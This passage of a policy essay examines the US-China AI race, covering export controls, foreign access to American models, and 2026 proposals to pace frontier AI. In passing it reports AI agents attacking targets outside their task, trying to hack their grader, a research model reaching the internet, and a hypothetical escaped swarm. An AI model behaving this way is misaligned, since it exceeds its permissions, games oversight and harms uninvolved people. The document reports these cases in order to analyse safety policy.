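| Meta | United States | D+ | F |
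| Z.ai | China | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

The three leading American laboratories scored clearly higher than the Chinese ones, as Anthropic claims. Among the remaining companies, nationality is a poor guide to the score, since xAI, which is also American, scored lower than two of the three Chinese companies. No company did well on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced systems and matters most for the risk that everyone bears.

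All this is a reason to worry about a world in which Chinese laboratories lead. It doesn't show that a close race makes anyone less careful, or that a longer American lead would help. DeepSeek was behind when it had weak safeguards. If being behind encourages recklessness, as it seemed to in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a longer American lead could make Chinese laboratories more reckless.

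Better evidence for Anthropic's claim comes from American companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Competition seems to be making these companies less cautious. But they also compete with one another, and a lead over China would not change that.

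Amodei told ChinaTalk that one American law can bind every American company, but nothing comparable binds both the United States and China. Opponents of safety laws say that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. He thinks they are right while the race is close, but that a long lead would remove their argument. Congress would still have to pass the law, and the 2028 paper doesn't ask for one. Its first scenario has American models 12 to 24 months ahead with the lead still growing, whereas a pause would normally shrink it.

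A delay in China could make the world safer in another way. Chinese laboratories often release their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can strip out the safeguards. If a model that can find software flaws became freely available two years after the first American one, defenders would have two years to fix those flaws. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. This benefit doesn't require anyone to pause, though people in other countries would share it only if their own hospitals and banks got the fixes in time.

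### Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, criticized the paper two weeks after it appeared. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares the company to a church that treats its beliefs as settled and keeps warning that the end is near. He picks out seven assumptions.

The first is that the next two years are decisive. In his 2025 essay, Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while the date in the new paper is 2028, which Ding takes as a sign that the date keeps moving. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic expects such systems by 2028 and they could arrive earlier. The leading models also already do a growing share of AI research, so progress has been faster than Ding's joke that AGI is always two years away implies.

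Ding's second, much more serious objection is to Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new military capability into the field in weeks. He studied more than ten earlier technologies of similarly wide use and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through new weapons. He concedes that self-improving AI might spread faster, but organisations would still have to adapt. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a while clearing up the AI's poor work, and an army would have far more to reorganise.

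If he is right, a lead of a year or two in models, including a Chinese one, matters less for military power than Anthropic thinks. Cyberattacks may be an exception because the work is already digital, as with the Firefox repairs, which took weeks.

The third assumption is that China would be better at putting equally good models to use. Ding replies that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and that by his measure China's army lags well behind America's in sharing technology and facilities with industry.

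Fourth, he rejects the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. American officials once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. He thinks it equally naive to expect Chinese AI to spread dictatorship to governments that had not already chosen it. The two national systems also overlap, since the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model. His argument is a better answer to the fear that other governments will imitate China than to the fear that AI will entrench existing dictatorships, because people in Xinjiang already live under a government that uses AI for repression.

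The last three objections are in footnotes, and Ding holds them less firmly:

- Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the party would have had first use of it for hacking. Ding sees some truth in this because China has rules on reporting software flaws to the state, but he finds the rules ambiguous and notes that Chinese researchers still disclose flaws publicly.
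- On distillation, he warns that broad restrictions could hurt American developers too. He adds that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books, is an odd company to complain about copying.
- On the claim that a close race discourages caution, he doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger.

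The Armstrong result he cites gives his argument little support, because it concerns the number of teams, whereas Anthropic's claim concerns how far ahead the leader is. In Armstrong's model, a longer lead can make the leader more careful.

The most important criticism of the essay came from one of his own readers, who objected that, apart from a single sentence, it dismisses the possibility of very rapid self-improvement. Anthropic's case depends on that possibility. If it is real, historical averages for electricity may be of little use in predicting what happens next.

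### Whether controls buy time or speed China up

Ding also argues that controls push China to build its own chip industry and to arrange supply chains that later controls can't affect. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites analysts who thought Nvidia's share of China's AI processor market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. In another forecast, Chinese suppliers take about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

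Defenders of the controls reply that a bigger share of a market short of chips is still very little computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* estimates that China's most advanced chipmaking process costs 40 to 50% more than its Taiwanese equivalent. Almost every AI researcher Lawfare's contributors met in China complained of a shortage of computing power. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its big chip subsidies years before the controls began, so Washington did not create Beijing's ambition to build a domestic chip industry.

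Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different periods. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Huawei would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but that this was almost irrelevant because the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest. Ding thinks AI may take a decade or more to affect national power, in which case the controls would weaken America's position just as it started to matter. They disagree mainly about timing. The speed of progress in 2026 supports Amodei's view of when powerful systems will exist, but it is weaker evidence of how soon they will change armies and economies.

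The effect on the rivalry is harder to measure. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the May paper ill-timed and said the company should have urged dialogue. In September Amodei again called for curbs on Chinese AI. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called his words "hostile" and "groundless", and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry also objected. These objections come from official or state-run sources, which would probably have complained about any controls. They are right that Anthropic has a commercial motive, since it would profit if its cheapest competitors ran short of chips, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

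In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu says he expects AI to overtake his own skills within a year and feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He is only one engineer, and the rivals he fears include other companies in general. But his attitude is close to what Ding would predict, and a government that shared it would be hard to persuade to slow down.

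Beijing has also begun to copy the use of export controls. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes talks in July about limiting foreign downloads of Chinese models. By late October, Concordia AI was explaining new Chinese export controls on AI, though it did not expect them to end open releases. But the two governments opened a dialogue on AI in May, the month of Anthropic's paper, so controls have not ruled out talks.

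Ding's most specific worry is about verifying an agreement to limit AI. Governments might one day do this through devices built into chips. If China runs only on Huawei's chips, American designers will have no part in building the devices in them, and each side will have to trust the other's hardware. A chip shortage can also hurt safety work directly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation among the uses for which Chinese developers lack leading chips.

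An invented example shows how these effects compare. Suppose that without tighter controls there is a 20% chance of an agreement worth 95. Otherwise, there is a 30% risk of catastrophe, worth 0, and a 70% chance of a future worth 100. The expected value is 75. Now suppose tighter controls halve the chance of agreement. The expected value rises to 81.5 if the leader uses the extra time to cut the risk to 20%, but falls to 72.5 if the leader only gets further ahead and the risk stays at 30%. The controls break even if the risk falls to about 27%, so a little extra caution would be enough. But if the controls cut the chance of agreement from 50% to 10%, the leader would have to bring the risk below 19% for them to be worthwhile.

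## What people outside the United States have received so far

How much foreigners gain from an American lead also depends on whether Americans share what they build. American companies already lead, so there is some early evidence. Since 2025, the US government has promoted American AI abroad but has also at times cut off foreigners' access to it.

### A menu for trusted buyers

The main American programme for spreading AI abroad is an export programme that President Trump set up by executive order in July 2025. According to the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), its purpose is to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, which runs the programme, also mentions American jobs.

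Companies apply in groups, and each group must offer a complete package of chips and data centres, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Normally, at least 51% of the hardware's value should come from the United States, and Americans should own at least 51% of the company behind the model. Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, can't take part, even as local subcontractors. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its own country. For example, a French company could supply its own closed model in a package for France but not for Senegal.

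By the end-of-June deadline, Commerce had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) quotes an official who called the programme "a race America has to win". On 16 November, Commerce chose the first 33 groups. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (Prokerala, 2026) counts 19 lead companies among them, including Microsoft and IBM. The programme is now called American SI Exports, short for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". The chosen groups get faster reviews of their export licences and priority referrals for federal financing.

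The programme requires less of other countries than Amodei's coalition would, because buyers don't have to support a strategy for promoting democracy. According to the US Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page, they need only be "trusted". The administration had already approved large chip sales to companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. But the programme sells AI, and its terms set no prices. Need is not one of the four things Commerce considers when it chooses packages, and training for local workers is optional. A selected package is not guaranteed an export licence or a loan.

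An applicant doesn't need a buyer, but naming a market where buyers are choosing between American and Chinese technology will usually strengthen its case. A poor country that China is courting is therefore more attractive than one nobody is courting. Eisenhower's help for India worked in much the same way.

Buyers can gain from a sale, and federal loans might pay for data centres in places that private lenders avoid. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Foreigners would gain very little from such approvals, since they would have got the same systems regardless. It is too early to tell whether the programme will do more than this, because Commerce chose the groups less than three weeks ago and began taking applications for single deals only on 30 November.

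### Nineteen days without the best models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, anywhere in the world, even if that person worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

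Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the restrictions altogether on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

A software company in Nairobi would have lost access to the two models for 19 days, and it could have used older or rival ones in the meantime. That loss is small, but it is more worrying that one letter from one department was enough to cut off every foreign customer. Americans lost access too, but only as a side effect, and some of them regained it before foreign customers did.

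The side effect may have protected foreigners by giving American customers a reason to complain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If they do start checking, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and few American voters would notice.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This kept the release from ordinary Americans as well as foreigners, but a large American bank could probably become a vetted partner much more easily than a hospital in Dhaka.

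Companies also restrict foreigners on their own initiative. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any business, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies from places where Claude isn't sold, such as China. Anthropic argued that such owners could be forced to share data with their governments and could use Claude to help build competing models. The Singapore office of a Chinese firm can't use Claude even if everyone who works there is Singaporean. The harm is limited because the staff can switch to another model, but ownership is an imprecise way to judge who is dangerous.

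The newest restriction closes one of the two workarounds that Anthropic complained about in its 2028 paper. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Most of the harm falls on people in China. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, would expect to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it lost all access to such data centres. Kimi users in other countries would also wait longer. Data centre owners in Southeast Asia may have to give up Chinese customers to keep buying American chips, though local companies might then be able to rent computing power more cheaply.

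### Who uses AI

The broadest figures on use come from Microsoft. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft starts from anonymous usage data on its own platforms and adjusts it for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Microsoft (2026) later published figures for the first quarter of 2026. The last row below comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's next report.

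| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 26.3% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 28.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 31.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 33.0% |

The gap in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft stresses. But the North's rate has stayed between 1.7 and 1.8 times the South's, so use is growing almost equally fast in both, proportionally. The averages also imply that about four-fifths of the world's working-age people and two-thirds of its AI users live in the South.

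The United States leads in AI but ranks 21st in the share of working-age people who use it, far behind the Emirates, at more than 70%, and Singapore, at 64%. People in rich, well-organised foreign countries have had no trouble getting access to American models.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that AI use drops sharply in countries with an income per head below $20,000, and that fewer than 10% of people use it in some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia. Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, which include electricity, internet connections and digital skills, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Neither a more generous policy on models nor a longer American lead would do much for a village without electricity.

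Language also affects how much people use AI. In Malawi and Laos, where the main languages are rare in training data, people use AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict. Better models can help. On a Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. AI use in South Korea rose from 26% in early 2025 to 41% by the second quarter of 2026, although government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoons also contributed. This is good evidence that progress in American laboratories can help foreigners without anyone planning it. But Korean is well documented and its speakers are rich customers, and companies have much less reason to work on Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language.

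The figures count someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as an engineer who runs a team of agents all day, so the gap in the use of the most advanced systems is probably wider than they show. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The periods also changed from half-years to quarters, so small differences between rows may mean little.

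### Free models from China

Much of the access to AI in poorer countries comes from the companies that the American strategy aims to hold back. DeepSeek offers a free chatbot that needs no credit card, and lets anyone download its model's weights, modify them and build products on them. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, all places where American services face restrictions or the government limits foreign technology. People in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions, partly because Huawei and other Chinese companies have promoted it there and built it into telecom services.

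Microsoft adds that open models can be used to extend China's geopolitical influence. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, because it competes with DeepSeek and leads one of the American export groups. It is probably right, but the American programme also aims to extend American influence, and a user in Lusaka can gain from a free chatbot regardless of why it is offered.

DeepSeek's weights are a more secure benefit than its chatbot. The company could start charging for the chatbot at any time, and anyone who uses it sends their questions to a company under Chinese law. But a university in Accra that has downloaded the weights can keep using them, on its own or rented computers, whatever Beijing or Washington decides. That makes the weights more secure than any of the benefits promised in Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's plans.

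These models may also suit poor countries fairly well. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most by adapting cheap, specialised "small AI" to local needs and languages, which is easier if they can modify the weights. The American export programme excludes Chinese open models from its packages, though a buyer could still run them separately.

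But nobody can take dangerous weights back from criminals either, and hospitals and banks in poor countries often have the fewest engineers to defend them. Suppose, as an invented example, that free weights are worth $20 a year to each of two billion people, or $40 billion in all. If a man-made pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion, the weights would do more harm than good if they raised the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than 0.4 percentage points. A dollar is worth more to a poor family, which favours openness, but a pandemic also kills people, and poor countries would probably get vaccines last.

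The case for openness is strong for models that add little to what a biology student could find in a library, but it weakens as models get better at biology and hacking. A staged release, like that of GLM-5.3, can keep much of the benefit of openness while giving defenders time to prepare.

### Whom people abroad trust

The views of people outside the United States are a useful check on arguments made on their behalf. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of adults in 25 countries, including the United States. The table gives the median across countries.

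| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Pew Research Center found that more people trust the United States than China to regulate AI, which is some support for people who prefer an American lead. But people trust the European Union most, and it has no company near the front of the race. Pew also found that more people trust their own country than trust the United States or China, so many would apparently rather not leave the rules to either.

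Trust in the United States on AI varies widely by country. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trust it, while people in 14 other countries, including most of those in Europe, broadly distrust it. The medians also give Greece the same weight as India, which has about two-fifths of all the people in the 25 countries. Weighting by population would raise the American figure.

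In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trust China than distrust it, and at least half also trust the United States. People there don't seem to think they have to choose between the two, and they might well prefer to have both as suppliers. In 19 countries, adults under 35 are more likely to trust China than those over 50 are. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trust China, compared with 21% of the older group.

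Pew asked about regulation, not about who should build superintelligence first, and it didn't survey people in China. According to IT-Online, the interviews outside the United States took place from January to April 2025. That was more than a year before Washington cut foreigners off from Mythos and Fable, so the survey can't show how the cutoff changed anyone's mind.

### The case for making foreigners wait

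Defenders of the restrictions reply that misuse would hurt people everywhere. A virus designed in one country would soon reach others, so foreigners also gain when the newest models go first to people who can be trusted with them. The events of June fit this argument fairly well. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted its restrictions after Anthropic added more safeguards. Limited release has also helped foreigners directly, since Mythos Preview helped fix flaws in Firefox, a browser used all over the world.

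Nationality is a poor way to identify dangerous users. As written, the June letter would have let an American fraudster keep using Mythos but barred a German hospital's security team. Commerce may have used export law because it was the quickest power available. The argument from misuse supports limits based on what people want to do with a model and how well they protect it, and those limits would apply to Americans too.

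Defenders also argue that the gains spread after a delay. Microsoft's figures support this, since the share of people using AI in the South rose by almost a quarter in about a year. At that pace the South would reach the North's early 2025 level around 2028, some three years after the North did. That is much better than the decade or more that many Africans waited for HIV drugs. But part of this spread comes from free Chinese models, so it can't all count as evidence for the American strategy. Whether a three-year delay is acceptable also depends on the product, since waiting for a better chatbot is a nuisance, but each year of waiting for a malaria vaccine would mean hundreds of thousands of deaths.

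### Without a second supplier

Foreigners who lose access to an American model today can turn to a Chinese one, much as India turned to French reactor fuel. A decisive American lead could remove that protection. For now, American companies also want foreigners' money, and Washington needs foreign resources. IANS reports that the United States had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals by July. The export programme favours places where China is competing. If China stopped being a serious competitor, that reason for helping poor countries would disappear. So foreigners may get a larger share now than they would later.

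It could also be smaller. Much of the secrecy of 2025 and 2026 comes from the fear that China will copy American models or catch up, and a country with a lead no rival could close would have less to fear. It would also be richer, so it could more easily afford to be generous. Events so far can't settle which effect would be stronger, because no state has had such a lead and the AI-designed medicines that make up much of the promised gain are not yet in clinics.

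The events of June show that, under current practice, the American government can end foreigners' access to a model within a day. A longer lead would not change this by itself. The government could give up some of that power now, with little disadvantage to itself, by promising foreign hospitals a notice period before it cuts them off or by exempting approved medical uses from export controls. The terms of the export programme include neither a notice period nor a medical exemption.

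## Slowing down without losing the lead: the 2026 pacing proposals and talks with China

Advocates of an American lead promise people abroad a share of the benefits and also more safety, because the leader could use part of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both made this argument before anyone had tried using a lead this way. In 2026 American companies were ahead, and several of their leaders said that progress had become too fast, so the year offers some evidence of whether the companies would use any of their lead for safety.

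### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, calls on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have plenty to study in the extra time.

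Two developments persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could be capable enough to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Much of that damage would fall on people outside the United States.

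He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

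Until the third step succeeds, democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because after that China would overtake them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he says in his November sequel, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even using up a 12-month lead would gain only the minimum extra time he wants, and a 6-month lead would gain half of that.

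This comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because a rival that copies the leader also slows down when the leader does, as in Gan's model. But it explains why Amodei wants two things that are hard to combine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asks the United States to pursue safety talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The talks could make the third step possible, and the controls would lengthen the lead in case the talks failed.

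The sequel also outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model it considered too dangerous, even one meant only for a company's own use. A speed limit would stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable.

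Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

### What the companies did

Anthropic took the first step on its own and has begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

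In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they interrupt the process by which each AI model helps build the next.

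| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period, which Amodei wants in law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also medians from very uncertain forecasts. The first row assumes that the waiting period lasts throughout rapid self-improvement. The second assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

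A delay of two or three days uses about 1% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use between 30% and 80% of it. So Anthropic has shown that a company can take precautions with almost no effect on America's lead. Nobody has yet tried a measure large enough to test whether the United States would give up a serious part of that lead.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that, besides delaying training, Anthropic had moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. This could do more for safety than one would expect from a delay of two or three days, because the benefit of a delay depends on what people do with the time.

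In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks. They look more like responses to problems than a planned use of a lead, but people in other countries benefit from either kind of pause.

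The timing gives only weak support to the argument that a lead makes companies careful. American companies were already ahead of China in 2025, when several of them weakened their promises to pause. By 2026 their lead had not grown, but their models had begun to behave in alarming ways. The lead probably made it easier for the companies to respond, but they were motivated more by fear of their own systems than by confidence about China.

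### How much safety a lead can buy

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025 that safety rules would barely reduce America's lead. The rules then under discussion mostly required companies to test their models and publish their safety plans, which takes a tiny share of the money and chips that go into training. America's advantage in computing power is large enough that such a small loss would make little difference.

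Amodei guesses that training costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, by a rough estimate, if safety work took 1% of American computing power, a tenfold advantage would become 9.9-fold and America would lose less than three days of its lead. If safety work took 10%, America would lose about four weeks, and if it took half, six months, which could be the entire lead.

Alexander is therefore right about ordinary safety rules, and anyone who opposes them because of China should object much more strongly to selling it chips. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 could shorten America's potential lead by at least ten months, according to the estimates for chips made in 2026. But his argument doesn't extend to the slowdown that many safety researchers now want. A country can test its models even in a close race, but it would need a long lead or an agreement to stop for a year without falling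 behind.

Lifland thinks even a year would fall far short. He and his colleagues believe making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because nobody is close to knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

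The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how much safety research remains. A modest American lead and some luck might allow time for a year or two of research, but no realistic lead would allow time for a decade of it. If a decade is needed, the desire for a safety margin is a reason to seek an agreement rather than a lead. The evidence doesn't settle how long the research will take, but an impartialist should still give some weight to the longer estimate, since people everywhere would be harmed if Amodei turned out to be too optimistic.

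If the United States paused first, it would send a more convincing signal than a speech would, because pausing requires a sacrifice. But Chinese laboratories might use the pause to catch up. The plan depends on American officials noticing this in time and being able to restart quickly enough.

### Critics on both sides

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he objects that Amodei never establishes what a "lead" is. A country can lead in some capabilities and not others, by a little or a lot, and for a month or a decade. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances should matter so much less.

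Nobody can decide how much of a lead to give up by slowing down without knowing how to measure that lead. America is some months ahead of China in published models and much further ahead in chips, but China is well ahead in electricity and manufacturing. An official who looked only at models might think America could delay three months without losing its lead, while one who looked only at chips might accept a delay of a year.

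Bauschard also asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Leaders who expect to fall permanently behind may race harder, or even attack, while they still can. Amodei's plan could ease this fear by slowing American progress, which gives China more time to act, but worsen it by tightening export controls, which gives China less. If Beijing notices the controls and doubts the slowdown, the plan could make it more anxious than either a race or a pause alone would.

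Bauschard's last objection returns to Tegmark's. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to outweigh every other source of national power. Amodei answers that careful companies can keep control, and the slowdown is meant to make that possible. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against a fast race than against Amodei's plan.

Other critics care less about the size of the lead than about who makes the decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the AI industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to go public and boasts of a potential $30 trillion market. A leading company that asks everyone to slow down is also asking its competitors not to catch up.

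Amodei's November proposals partly address this, since they would let the government block models and have outsiders test them. They do much less for people abroad. An American agency would answer to American voters, and companies in democratic countries could agree on a pace that suited them without consulting anyone in Dhaka or Nairobi. People outside the leading states would still be safer with a limit on the pace of AI development, even if they had no say in it, so their exclusion is a reason to include them in the decision rather than to drop the plan.

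Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues for greater caution. He considers Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes that a leading company can draw others into a "race to the top" on safety, but Mowshowitz replies that a company must race towards superintelligence to stay in the lead, which pushes its rivals to do the same. But he agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as the three bills on chip controls that Amodei supports.

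The opposite complaint is that any slowdown helps China. President Trump takes something close to this view. When he agreed to an AI alert system with Xi Jinping in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

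Bessent has a point about defence, because whoever has the best models can find and fix software flaws first. People abroad gain too if America shares the fixes. But a delay of a few days would not endanger that advantage. In the same interview, he said that China's own chip industry was probably many years behind. If so, America has some time to spare, and his argument counts much more against a long unilateral halt than against the measures companies have taken.

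### Three summits and an alert channel

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The main agreements on AI came from the second and third meetings.

Before the September summit, Bessent led the American side in talks on AI and trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls them candid, in-depth and constructive. At the summit, the leaders agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

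The American and Chinese governments used different names for AI in their statements about the talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's statement that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, is almost identical but says "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but a treaty would need both sides to agree on much harder definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

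As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel, which incidents they would report or what the other side should do after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. For example, if a swarm of American AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese power companies, China might mistake it for an American military operation. A telephone call could then prevent a war if the people who answered believed it.

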